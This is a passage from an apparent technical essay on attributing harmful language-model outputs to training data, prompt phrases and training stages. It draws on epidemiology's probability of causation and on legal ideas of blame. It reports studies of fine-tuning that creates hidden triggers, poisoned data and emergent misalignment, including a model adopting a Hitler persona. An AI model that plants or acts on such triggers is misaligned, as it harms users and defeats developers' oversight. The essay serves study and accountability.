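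Ordinary fine-tuning can create triggers by accident. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes such as teaching. Almost none of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, but 7.1% were misaligned when the researchers presented the same questions as preparation for a class. A control model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. The excess fraction is therefore close to 100% for each cause, the insecure code and the wording.

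The underlying model is another component cause. When Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same training and the same wording, only 0.3% of its answers were misaligned.

The user may not know that a phrase in the prompt affects the model's behaviour. In another experiment, 20% of the fine-tuning data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

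### A two-by-two example

Triggers are rarely all-or-nothing. Suppose a set of training examples and a phrase in the prompt each make harmful outputs somewhat more common, and together make them much more common. The table gives invented rates of harmful output.

| | Prompt without the phrase | Prompt with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the examples | 0.1% | 1% |
| Model trained with the examples | 2% | 20% |

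When users type the phrase to the model trained with the examples, the rate of harmful outputs is 20%. Removing the examples lowers it to 1%, so the data's excess fraction is 19/20, or 95%. Removing the phrase instead lowers it to 2%, so the prompt's excess fraction is 90%. The fractions add up to 185%, although removing both causes would prevent only 99.5% of the harmful outputs.

The Shapley rule divides the 20 percentage points by averaging over the two orders in which we could introduce the causes:

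data: ½[(2 − 0.1) + (20 − 1)] = 10.45 points, or 52.25%

prompt: ½[(1 − 0.1) + (20 − 2)] = 9.45 points, or 47.25%.

The remaining 0.1 points, or 0.5%, are the background rate. These figures add up to 100% only because the rule divides the overlap equally. The examples alone add 1.9 points and the phrase alone adds 0.9, while the other 17.1 points appear only when both are present.

These shares apply to people who typed the phrase. If one prompt in 1,000 contains it, a million prompts will produce about 200 harmful outputs with the phrase and 19,980 without it. Removing the phrase from every prompt would prevent 180 of these 20,180 outputs, or 0.9%. Removing the training examples would still prevent 95% of them. The phrase can therefore be responsible for most of the harmful outputs its users receive, even though it accounts for almost none of the total.

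### Interaction depends on the scale

Epidemiologists say that two causes interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the example, the separate effects add up to 2.8 percentage points and the joint effect is 19.9 points, so the interaction seems very large.

On a logarithmic scale it disappears. The examples multiply the rate by 20, from 0.1% to 2%, and the phrase multiplies it by 10, from 0.1% to 1%. Together they multiply it by 200, which is exactly 20 × 10. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

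ln 200 = ln 20 + ln 10, or 5.30 = 3.00 + 2.30.

Because their effects do not overlap, the data gets 3.00/5.30 = 56.5% and the prompt gets 2.30/5.30 = 43.5%, whichever is counted first. These are shares of the rise above the background rate. On the probability scale, the shares are 52.5% and 47.5%.

If the rate with both causes were 2.9% instead of 20%, the results would be reversed. The joint effect would be 2.8 points, so there would be no interaction in the probabilities. But the rate would be only 29 times the background rate, far below the 200 times expected from multiplying, so there would be a strong negative interaction in the logarithms. Log-odds, the scale ContextCite uses, can give a different result again. With the original rates, the two causes together multiply the odds by about 250, compared with 206 from multiplying their separate effects, which is a small positive interaction.

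An analysis on the logarithmic scale can find no interaction between the prompt and the data, and divide the harm into shares that add up to the total, even when most of the harm needed both. If neither the prompt nor the data ever prevents a harmful output, at least 17.1 of the 20 points are outputs that needed both.

This matters because influence functions usually measure changes in a reply's log-probability. In the example, the training data raises the logarithm of the harmful rate by 3.00 with either prompt, but it adds 1.9 harmful outputs per 100 ordinary prompts and 19 per 100 prompts with the phrase. An investigator who looked only at the logarithm would wrongly conclude that the prompt makes no difference to how much harm the data does. Someone counting victims needs the probabilities. Logarithms are more useful for finding a source that multiplies a rare harm, because its effect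 in percentage points may be too small to notice.

### What "without the prompt" means

The 90% for the prompt assumes that the user would otherwise have typed a question that produces harmful output 2% of the time. If she would instead have typed a similar phrase with a rate of 12%, the excess fraction is (20 − 12)/20, or 40%. The model always needs some input, so an investigator who removes part of a prompt must specify what the model receives instead.

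Deletion is the usual choice, but it can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that reads, "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. They mention a placeholder as an alternative. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, instead keep the words in place and gradually reduce the model's attention to them. They report that researchers have not agreed on how to implement this partial removal.

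Replacing a phrase with a harmless one is difficult. Dubiński and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, which is intended to make a model misbehave only when asked. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts, asking for the unwanted behaviour or explaining it, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. The training data in this study included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the added instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

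Most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Some models also did so at a substantial rate when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". An investigator who tested the instruction by substituting its opposite would therefore underestimate its effect. These tests also asked for answers in a special format used in the training data, and nothing unusual happened without that format. The nearly 100% rate required the training, the format and the instruction together.

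*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a way to choose better replacements. It compares the model's internal activity on different prompts and finds that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour tend to produce activity closer to that produced by the training-time instruction. This similarity predicts a prompt's strength as a trigger better than similarity of wording does. An investigator could therefore look for a replacement that produces internal activity far from the trigger's, but would still have to test the model's answers to confirm that the replacement is harmless.

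"Without the training data" needs the same care, so an investigator should choose both replacements before filling in a two-by-two table.

### When the prompt and the weights contain the same knowledge

A prompt and training data can also be redundant causes. Suppose a false medical claim appears both in the training data and in a web page included in the prompt. If the model repeats the claim 80% of the time when at least one source is present, and never when both are absent, removing only one source doesn't change that rate. Both excess fractions are therefore zero, whereas in the trigger example they added up to 185%.

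In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested what context attribution does in this situation. They fine-tuned one copy each of three openly available models, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on cybersecurity documents. Fine-tuning gave the models much of the knowledge they needed to answer 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Without supporting text, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

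For each question, Trinh and colleagues then built a context from six relevant passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents kept out of fine-tuning. They shuffled the passages, had GPT-4o smooth them into a single text, and recorded each passage's source. They then scored the passages with four attribution methods. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM measure changes in the reply's log-probability, while TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the reply and the context.

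After fine-tuning, the scores from the three log-probability methods fell. The passages still contained the same information, but the models depended on them less. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

The order of the passages also changed. Trinh and colleagues compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score a little over 0.3 on average, so agreement for the least stable methods was close to chance. Some of the instability may be unrelated to shared knowledge, because fine-tuning changes a model in other ways too. Fine-tuning another copy on unrelated documents would show how much of the instability comes from those other changes.

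Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could reveal which passages the model already knew. They used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model got wrong. They converted each method's scores into labels by assuming that if a relevant passage had little effect, the model's weights already contained its information. The best method, TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, labelled 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

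This is strong evidence that a low score does not prove that a passage is irrelevant, but weaker evidence that the methods measure the effect of removal badly. On three ordinary datasets of questions and news articles, ContextCite's scores had an LDS of 0.77 to 0.97, so they predicted the effects of deletions well. In the labelling test, the fine-tuned model could answer the questions without any passages. Removing a passage should therefore make little difference wherever it came from, so the scores are of little use for identifying its origin. The labels also record where a passage came from, which may not match how it affected the answer, because a model trained on a passage can still use the copy in its prompt.

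A low removal score, like an excess fraction of zero, doesn't show whether the passage helped to produce the answer. Trinh and colleagues point out that deleting a passage from the prompt doesn't delete what the model learned from it.

Redundancy also occurs within the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the three passages TracLLM ranked highest improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy as much as all six did. But removing those three lost only 44% of the improvement, because the other three supplied much of the same information.

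An investigator can detect overlap between the prompt and the weights by testing models with and without the relevant training, each with and without the passage in the prompt. If the passage has a large effect on the original model and a small one on the fine-tuned model, the two sources probably duplicate each other. In the trigger example, the phrase has a larger effect on the model trained with the examples. Scores for the finished model alone show neither pattern. The comparison requires a copy of the model without the relevant training. A developer may have a copy from before fine-tuning, but is unlikely to have one pretrained on a corpus that omits a particular topic.

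### Skipping a stage of training

A company may care more about which stage of training caused a problem than about which examples did, because different teams or suppliers often run different stages.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect by asking how the model would behave if the updates in that stage had not happened. If K is the last training step and S is the set of steps in the stage, the effect is

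τ(S) = B(θ_K) − B(θ_K without S),

where B is usually the log-likelihood of the correct answer, so a positive effect means that the stage made that answer more likely. In the counterfactual run, the next stage starts from the weights as they were before the skipped stage, and then trains on the same data as before. This is what Rege calls replay, so it would be the wrong counterfactual if a later stage used reinforcement learning.

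Retraining gives the effect directly but is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from records of the original run. They start with a single step t, which moved the weights from θ_t to θ_{t+1}. Skipping it would remove that movement, and the later steps would then shrink, enlarge or redirect the difference. For simple gradient descent, the estimated effect is

τ̂(t) = ∇B(θ_K)ᵀ [∏ (I − η_k H_k)] (θ_{t+1} − θ_t),

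where the product runs over all the steps k after t. This is close to the trajectory-based formula for a single example, but it starts from the whole movement in a step instead of one example's gradient. The full version includes momentum, which carries part of each movement into the next step, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The estimated effect of a stage is the sum of the estimates for its steps.

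Adding the steps' effects assumes that each step's effect doesn't depend on whether the others happened. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and a stage consists of two steps, each moving the weight halfway towards 6. The weight goes to 3 and then to 4.5. If we skip either step, it ends at 3, so each step has an effect of 1.5, and the formula gives exactly this. These effects add up to 3, but if we skip both steps the weight stays at 0, so the true effect of the stage is 4.5. The estimate is a third too low because the steps partly substitute for each other.

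Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimator's error, but their proof uses a slightly different sum, which adds up the movements within the stage without passing them through the stage's other steps. In the example, this gives 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, the correct answer. A developer who has saved copies of the model can calculate this sum by subtracting the weights at the start of the stage from those at the end, and then has to approximate only the effect of later stages. The error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, so estimates for early stages such as pretraining are the least trustworthy.

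To test the estimates, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages on different kinds of data, then retrained them, skipping one stage. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across test examples.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blonde hair in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting toxic online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
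| Detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These results are good for most stages, though the X-ray task doesn't show the expected improvement from early to late. But like the LDS, a correlation doesn't test whether the estimates are the right size, so a high correlation doesn't justify saying that a stage caused a particular percentage of a behaviour.

Developers can still use the estimates to decide which parts of training to examine. In the experiment on toxic comments, the model could learn to rely on words for race, gender or religion instead of on toxicity. Zhang and colleagues divided the training run into ten stages and estimated how much each one strengthened or weakened this reliance. The reliance decreased when they skipped the three stages estimated to strengthen it most, and increased when they skipped the two estimated to weaken it.

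The method works less well when the cause is spread out. When Zhang and colleagues scattered poisoned images evenly across all the training batches, the scores were worse at distinguishing the poisoned batches because every batch contained a similar mixture. They also leave open whether the method can work for very large models. The largest language model in their tests of computing requirements had 410 million weights, and they trained fewer than a million additional weights on top of it.

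Knowing the exact effect of each stage would not be enough to divide responsibility for an output among the stages, because they can be joint causes. In the career experiment, for example, most of the misaligned answers needed both pretraining and the fine-tuning on bad advice.

The effect of a training stage also depends on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The final model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only about 0.1% of the time, so skipping the insecure code would have changed almost nothing on those questions. When they asked for the answers in a coding format, the rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o, so the insecure code still had an effect after the later training.

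## Probability of causation: from a rate of harm to a single output

The rates in the last section describe many answers, but a user who asked the career model for quick money, received a plan for fraud and followed it wants to know about one. Retraining may show that a contractor's 600 answers raise the rate of misaligned answers from 40% to 45%, but it doesn't establish whether the user would have received the plan without them.

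Courts face the same gap in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), a guide for American judges, separates general causation (whether an agent can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's disease). Epidemiologists study only general causation, so judges have had to decide for themselves how to get from there to specific causation. The Federal Judicial Center's fourth edition (2025) has since replaced the 2011 text.

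### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that an outcome which occurred would not have occurred without a certain factor. It applies the but-for test to a single case. Let X record whether the source was in the training data, Y whether the answer was harmful, and Y₀ whether the answer would have been harmful without the source. Then

PN = P(Y₀ = no | X = yes, Y = yes).

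Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much data can reveal about this probability. The simplest case is a randomised trial, in which people with and without the exposure have the same prospects. Developers can create similar conditions by giving the same questions to models trained with and without a source. If p₁ is the rate of harm with the source and p₀ is the lower rate without it,

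(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

Suppose 1,000 users each receive one answer, and the rate of harmful answers is 20% with the source and 10% without it. Then 200 users receive a harmful answer with the source, and 100 would receive one without it. If those 100 users are all among the 200, half of the 200 harmful answers would have occurred anyway, and PN is 50%. If none of them are, all 200 harmful answers depended on the source, and PN is 100%. In that case, the source also prevented harmful answers to 100 other users. Any overlap between these extremes fits the two rates, so PN can be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

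The upper limit falls below 100% only when the two rates add up to more than 100%. With rates of 90% and 60%, 900 of 1,000 users receive a harmful answer with the source and 600 would without it. At least 500 users are in both groups, so at most 400 of the 900 harmful answers depended on the source. PN is then between 33% and 44%.

A larger experiment would measure the two rates more precisely but would not narrow the range between the limits. Tian and Pearl prove that the limits are sharp, so nobody can tighten them without further assumptions or other kinds of data.

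Both limits are 100% when the harm never occurs without the factor. The National Academies' manual gives the example of asbestosis, a disease that only asbestos causes. The model that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on poisonous fish recipes may be a similar case. It gave misaligned answers when the user was bored on a fishing trip but not on a road trip. If the true rate of such answers on the road trip is zero, every misaligned answer depended on the mention of fishing.

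A high PN is evidence that the factor made a difference, but the factor may have contributed even if its PN or excess fraction is zero.

### Sources that also prevent harm

Monotonicity, called "no prevention" in epidemiology, is the assumption that a source never prevents a harmful answer. Everyone who would have been harmed without the source is then also harmed with it, so the overlap is complete and PN equals its lower limit, 1 − 1/RR. This formula is known as the attributable fraction among the exposed. Tian and Pearl object to that name because the formula only compares two rates. It measures attribution only if the groups are comparable and monotonicity holds, and they complain that researchers rarely state either assumption.

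Monotonicity is a strong assumption because it fails if the source protected even one user, no matter how much the source raised the overall rate of harm. The assumption may be reasonable for some poisons, but it is doubtful for training data. For example, the least influential fifth of the career dataset prevented some misaligned answers while the rest of the data was present. A contractor's 600 answers could easily include some that raise the rate of harm and others that lower it.

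Separate rates for different kinds of question can reveal opposite effects that the overall rate hides. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* gives an example that we can apply to a model. The source raises the rate of harm from 10% to 40% on the half of the questions that ask for career advice, and lowers it from 80% to 10% on the other half, which describe emergencies. The overall rate falls from 45% to 25%, so the source seems to protect users.

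Suppose the model with the source answers 500 questions about careers and 500 about emergencies, and gives 200 harmful answers on careers and 50 on emergencies. At most 50 of the 200 would have occurred without the source, so at least 150 depended on it. PN is therefore at least 60% (150 of the 250 harmful answers), even though the source lowers the overall rate of harm. For a user who asked about careers, PN is at least 75% (150 of 200).

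An investigator can go further than a doctor by running the user's exact prompt through both models thousands of times. If the source raises the rate of harm on that prompt from 2% to 60%, PN is at least about 97%, regardless of the source's effect on other prompts.

When the lower limit combines many kinds of question, chance errors don't cancel out, because it counts the kinds on which the source raises the rate of harm and ignores those on which it lowers it. For example, a source might have no effect, so that the rate of harm is 20% with or without it, but errors might make the measured difference +5 points for half the kinds of question and −5 points for the other half. The average difference is zero, but the lower limit includes only the positive errors, which average 2.5 points over all the questions. It therefore wrongly implies that at least 12.5% of the harmful answers (2.5 out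 of 20) depended on the source.

*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* deals with this by assuming that few groups have an effect close to zero, which allows it to derive confidence intervals without requiring monotonicity. The assumption is hard to test, and the paper suggests using broader groups if narrow ones show almost no effect. This advice matters for training data because a single source probably has almost no effect on how a model answers most kinds of question.

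Records of who chose an exposure can also narrow the range. Tian and Pearl imagine a trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. The trial alone shows that PN for a death on the drug is at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, patients choose for themselves, and 2 of 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and the non-users account for all 28. Both users who died would therefore have survived without the drug, so PN is 100%. A company whose customers choose between two versions of a model could combine an experiment with its usage records in the same way.

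### The doubling of risk

In most civil cases, claimants must show that their claims are more likely true than not. Some American courts have reasoned that a risk ratio (RR) above 2 meets this standard, because (RR − 1)/RR is then above 50%. In litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal court in California required evidence of a doubled risk to prove that the implants had caused a particular woman's disease. British judges discussed the doubled-risk rule in Sienkiewicz v Greif, a case about asbestos.

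If the comparison is fair, a risk ratio above 2 puts PN above 50%, with or without monotonicity. But a ratio below 2 puts only the lower limit of PN below 50%, so PN itself could still be higher. The contractor's work has a risk ratio of 45/40, or about 1.1, so a court that required doubling would reject the user's claim, even though PN could be anything from 11% to 100%.

A risk ratio below 2 does not show that the probability of causation is below one half, because even in a perfectly fair comparison of exposed and unexposed people, that probability depends on how the exposure produces the disease. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticised this reverse inference in a 1999 article whose title calls it "a methodologic error that has become a social problem". His argument builds on a 1989 paper by Robins and Greenland. The journal version of Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of causation*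 credits that paper with a counterfactual definition of the probability.

Greenland's main concern is exposures that make a disease begin earlier. In Greenland and Robins's example of soldiers exposed to radiation, 24 developed leukaemia when 18 were expected. The risk ratio is only 1.33, but the radiation may have made all 24 cases begin earlier.

Morfeld gives an even smaller example, with two exposed people and an unexposed twin of each. One exposed person dies during the study, and his twin dies later in the study. The other pair survives. Suppose the study lasts 20 years and the deaths occur after 5 and 10 years. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people have died, so the risk ratio is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero. Using death rates instead gives a fraction of 17%, since there is one death in 25 years of life for the exposed pair and one in 30 for the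 unexposed pair. But the exposure brought forward the only death among the exposed, so the correct figure for earlier death is 100%. The outcome must therefore be stated precisely, because PN is zero for "dead within 20 years" and 100% for "dead within five years".

The National Academies' manual lists acceleration and prevention among the problems with the doubling rule. It adds that the claimant must resemble the people in the study and that the agent must not interact with another cause, as asbestos does with smoking.

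Other evidence can also change the threshold. If genes account for half of the cases that occur without the agent, and tests rule out a genetic cause for a particular patient, a risk ratio above 1.5 may be enough. Suppose the risk is 10 in 1,000 without the agent and 15 in 1,000 with it. Ruling out a genetic cause leaves 5 of the original 10 cases to compare with the 5 extra cases from the agent.

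Courts disagree about how strictly to apply the rule. One judge quoted in the manual refused to require claimants to show a ratio of 2, and weighed the ratio together with everything else the expert had relied on. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, goes further and argues that epidemiological evidence alone cannot settle whether causation is more likely than not when the ratio is below 2.

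The doubling rule is no more reliable for models than for diseases, because prevention is a concern for every answer a model gives. Acceleration is not a concern for a single answer, though it would be if the question were how soon a user received a first harmful answer.

### Drawing the answer again

Chance affects a model's answer both during training, when it determines the order of the data and often some of the starting weights, and during use, when it determines which tokens the software picks. To ask "Would this answer have been harmful without the source?", we therefore need to specify what happens to these random choices when we remove the source.

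One option is to assume that the software draws a new answer without the source, independently of the original draw. The new answer is harmless with probability 1 − p₀, so PN is 1 − p₀. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (Tian and Wu, 2024) studies this assumption as an alternative to monotonicity, treating the outcomes with and without the factor as independent among cases with the same known characteristics. Independence and monotonicity each give a single value for PN, but the values can be very different.

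| Rate with the source | Rate without it | PN if the source never prevents harm | PN with an independent draw | Highest possible PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 45% | 40% | 11% | 60% | 100% |
| 45% | 5% | 89% | 95% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

The last row shows a serious flaw in using an independent draw to attribute harm. Suppose the source is a poem about daffodils that has no effect on the model. The rate of harm is 10% with or without the poem, but a new draw would be harmless 90% of the time, so PN is 90%. That figure measures only the effect of drawing again. Tian and Wu prove that independence allows more precise estimates than monotonicity does, but the added precision doesn't help if the estimate measures something other than the source's effect.

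### A distribution of possible models

Chance in training raises the same problem. MAGIC avoids it by fixing the training run and predicting how that one model would have changed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. It defines an example's influence as how removing it changes the distribution of some measured behaviour.

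The difference can be a change in the average, which most earlier work measured, or in the variance. It can also be the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a simple regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that one example had the largest effect on the average prediction. Removing a different example changed the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable from run to run. They also searched a set of handwritten digits for examples that affect the variance a lot and the average very little, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

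To avoid retraining for every example, they train several models and trace each training run step by step to calculate how the final parameters depend on the weight given to the example. They then shift each model's parameters accordingly. In a test on data about concrete, the predicted distribution was closer to that of retrained models than the original distribution was. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this calculation after long enough training, even if the loss isn't shaped like a single bowl. This helps explain why influence functions can work for neural networks.

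A source can matter for a single harmful answer even if it only changes how much the rate of harmful answers varies between training runs, and not the average. Suppose that without the source, every run produces a model that gives harmful answers 20% of the time. With the source, half of the runs produce a model with a rate of 0% and half produce one with a rate of 40%. The average is still 20%, so the risk ratio is 1 and the source appears to have no effect. But every harmful answer with the source comes from a model with a 40% rate, and that rate would have been 20% without the source, so PN is at least 50%.

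Comparing distributions can also miss a difference between individual runs. Half of the runs might go badly with or without the source, but removing it could change which ones. The two distributions would be identical, so the distributional influence would be zero, even if the run that produced the user's answer would have gone well without the source. Even the poem about daffodils could have this effect, if tiny changes early in training determine which runs go badly. On a strict but-for test, the poem would then have caused the harm. But a developer choosing training data would have no reason to remove it, because the next run would be just as likely to go badly without it.

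### Reusing the same random numbers

An investigator might try to determine whether the source caused a particular output by fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random numbers. The models trained with and without the source would then answer the same prompt using the same random numbers, and the investigator could compare their answers one by one.

The result depends on how the software turns random numbers into choices. Suppose each answer is either harmful or harmless, with a harmful rate of 20% for the model with the source and 10% for the model without it, and the software draws a number u between 0 and 1. If it picks the harmful answer whenever u is below the harmful rate, the first model gives a harmful answer for u below 0.2 and the second for u below 0.1. Half of the first model's harmful answers would have occurred anyway, so PN is 50%. Now suppose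 the software for the second model lists the options in the opposite order and picks the harmful answer when u is above 0.9. No value of u then gives a harmful answer from both models, so PN is 100%. Both versions produce the correct rates, so testing either model's answers alone could not distinguish them. The rule that matches the chance outcomes of one model with those of the other is called a coupling.

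Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, make the general point that a model's probabilities do not determine its counterfactual answers. They resolve the ambiguity by choosing a particular sampling method, called Gumbel-max. For each possible token t, the software draws a random number gₜ from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It then picks the token with the largest value of

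ln pₜ + gₜ,

where pₜ is the token's probability. This method picks each token with exactly the right probability. To find the counterfactual answer, the software changes the probabilities and reuses the same values of gₜ.

Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that if the noise stays the same, another token can replace the original only if its probability has grown relative to the original's. For example, the software might pick A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If the probabilities then change to 0.7 and 0.3, it will pick A again with the same noise.

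In one illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model outputs that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. Changing "blue" to "purple" and generating the rest with new noise gives an unrelated continuation. With the original noise, the reply keeps its structure and describes purple as the colour of lavender. Reusing only the initial seed would misalign the random numbers, because the edited text that the model continues from has a different number of tokens than the original prompt. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes very little memory. They implemented the method on two open models with about eight billion weights each.

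Some work reuses the random noise from sampling an answer to see how that answer would have changed if the text had been different, keeping the model the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) changes the model instead, which is closer to removing training data. If nobody saved the noise, the method works backwards from the text to noise values that could have produced it. An investigator could use the same approach to ask how a model retrained without a source would have answered.

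But stability also favours the conclusion that the output would have been harmful without the source. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token that the model actually produced. In the example with rates of 20% and 10%, a new draw from the model without the source is harmful 10% of the time. If we use only the noise that made the original answer harmful, the model without the source gives a harmful answer 50% of the time. With two possible answers, Gumbel-max always gives the lowest PN of any coupling consistent with the rates.

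With more than two possible answers, PN also depends on how probability is divided among the harmless answers. Suppose the model with the source gives harmful advice 20% of the time and harmless advice 80% of the time. Without the source, it gives harmful advice 10% of the time, gives harmless advice 10% of the time, and refuses the other 80%. The harmful rates are the same as before, but under Gumbel-max the probability that both models give harmful advice on the same noise is 1/13. PN is then 1 − (1/13)/(1/5), or about 62%. If we treated refusals and harmless advice as one category, it would be 50%.

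Real answers are harder to compare because they contain hundreds of tokens. Once the two models produce different tokens, they apply the same noise to different texts, and the answers can become increasingly different. Chatzi and colleagues also warn that stability can fail when the software excludes unlikely tokens before sampling, a common practice.

A company that logged its random numbers could reproduce its sampling software's behaviour exactly, so the counterfactual question would have a definite answer for that software. But with a sampler like the one that uses u, the answer could change if a programmer listed the tokens in a different order, and it would be strange for a contractor's responsibility for fraud to depend on that order.

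Training runs have no natural coupling either. Without the contractor's 600 answers, the career experiment would take about 331 steps instead of 369, and the same seed would probably shuffle the remaining 5,300 answers into a completely different order. The investigator could instead keep the original batches of 16 and remove the contractor's answers from them, leaving about 14 answers per batch on average. The two procedures could produce different models and different verdicts about the same answer.

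The limits on PN do not depend on any of these choices. An investigator can train several models with and without the source, run the user's prompt many times on each, and report the range of PN that the two average rates of harm allow. If the lower limit is 97%, the answer almost certainly depended on the source under any coupling. If the range is 11% to 100%, a seed-matched comparison can produce a single figure, but that figure depends on the coupling as much as on the training data.

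## Blame and liability: what a causal share leaves undecided

Suppose an investigator finds that the probability of necessity for the contractor's 600 answers is at least 97%. The user would almost certainly not have received the plan for fraud without those answers, but the contractor may have done nothing wrong. Perhaps the company ordered bad career advice to train a filter that detects it, and an employee later copied the file into the wrong dataset. The contractor's answers would then be a cause of the harm, but any blame would fall on the employee or the company.

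### From score to blame

The argument that turns attribution scores into shares of blame has three premises:

1. The score of a training example measures how much it contributed to the harm.
2. We can divide the contributions into shares that add up to the whole harm.
3. Each party's share of the fault equals the share that its examples contributed.

If all three are true, a contractor whose answers receive 30% of the total score deserves 30% of the blame.

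The premise about measurement is only partly true. Influence scores can predict the effect of small changes to the training data, but they can also be zero for every example in a dataset that caused the harm. When causes act jointly, the premise about division requires a convention such as the Shapley value. An investigator can work around the first problem by retraining the model and the second by stating which convention she used. But no experiment on a model can establish the premise about fault, because fault depends on what people knew, intended and owed to others.

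### Writers who did nothing wrong

The work of Vetter and colleagues is a good test of whether a larger contribution means greater fault. They studied features, which are directions in a model's internal activity, in four openly available models. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated such features most strongly. Most of the top documents were blogs, opinion posts or fan-site descriptions of fictional characters, and some were first-person accounts of abuse.

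If these texts taught models how a villain talks, their authors contributed to emergent misalignment. But a fan who summarised a villain's career did nothing wrong, and neither did a woman who described the abuse she had suffered. She had no reason to expect that her account would help an assistant give bad advice, and a higher attribution score would not make her more blameworthy.

The evidence that these authors contributed is also incomplete. Vetter and colleagues describe the link as correlational, since a text can activate a feature that the model learned from other texts. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so the million documents were a stand-in for it. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not make models reliably misaligned. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on the documents rewritten as questions and answers raised its misalignment rate to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for random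 documents rewritten the same way. The subject of the texts therefore seems to matter, but a controlled pretraining experiment would be needed to show that the models learned these features from them, and even that would not show that the authors were at fault.

### What the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern avoid this mistake by defining blame separately from responsibility. An agent's degree of blame is

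Σ P(s) × r(s),

where the sum runs over the situations s that the agent thought possible before acting. P(s) is the probability the agent gave to each situation, and r(s) is the agent's degree of responsibility for the harm in that situation.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each marksman thought there was a 1/10 chance that his own shot would kill, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

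The same thing could happen with training data. Suppose ten contractors each write a batch of sabotaged answers, knowing the company will choose one batch at random. An attribution method can find a contribution only from the batch the company used, but all ten contractors are equally to blame. The contractor who wrote bad advice for a filter may have thought there was a 2% chance that the company would train an assistant on it. If his degree of responsibility would be 1 in that case, his degree of blame is 0.02. A saboteur who wrote the same words, certain that the company would train an assistant on them, would have a degree of blame of 1.

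Chockler and Halpern add that the law often asks what an agent should have believed. A doctor who prescribes a drug with a dangerous side effect is still to blame even if they had not read about it. Under this standard, blame depends on when the agent acted. A company that fine-tuned an assistant on bad career advice in 2024 could say that nobody expected broad misalignment to follow. That excuse has been much weaker since Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, even though the training affects the model in the same way.

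The formula is still an incomplete account of blame because it leaves out what the agent intended and what the agent would have had to give up to act differently. The formula also requires probabilities that people rarely write down, so an investigator would have to reconstruct them from emails, contracts and published research.

### Two responsible parties and one loss

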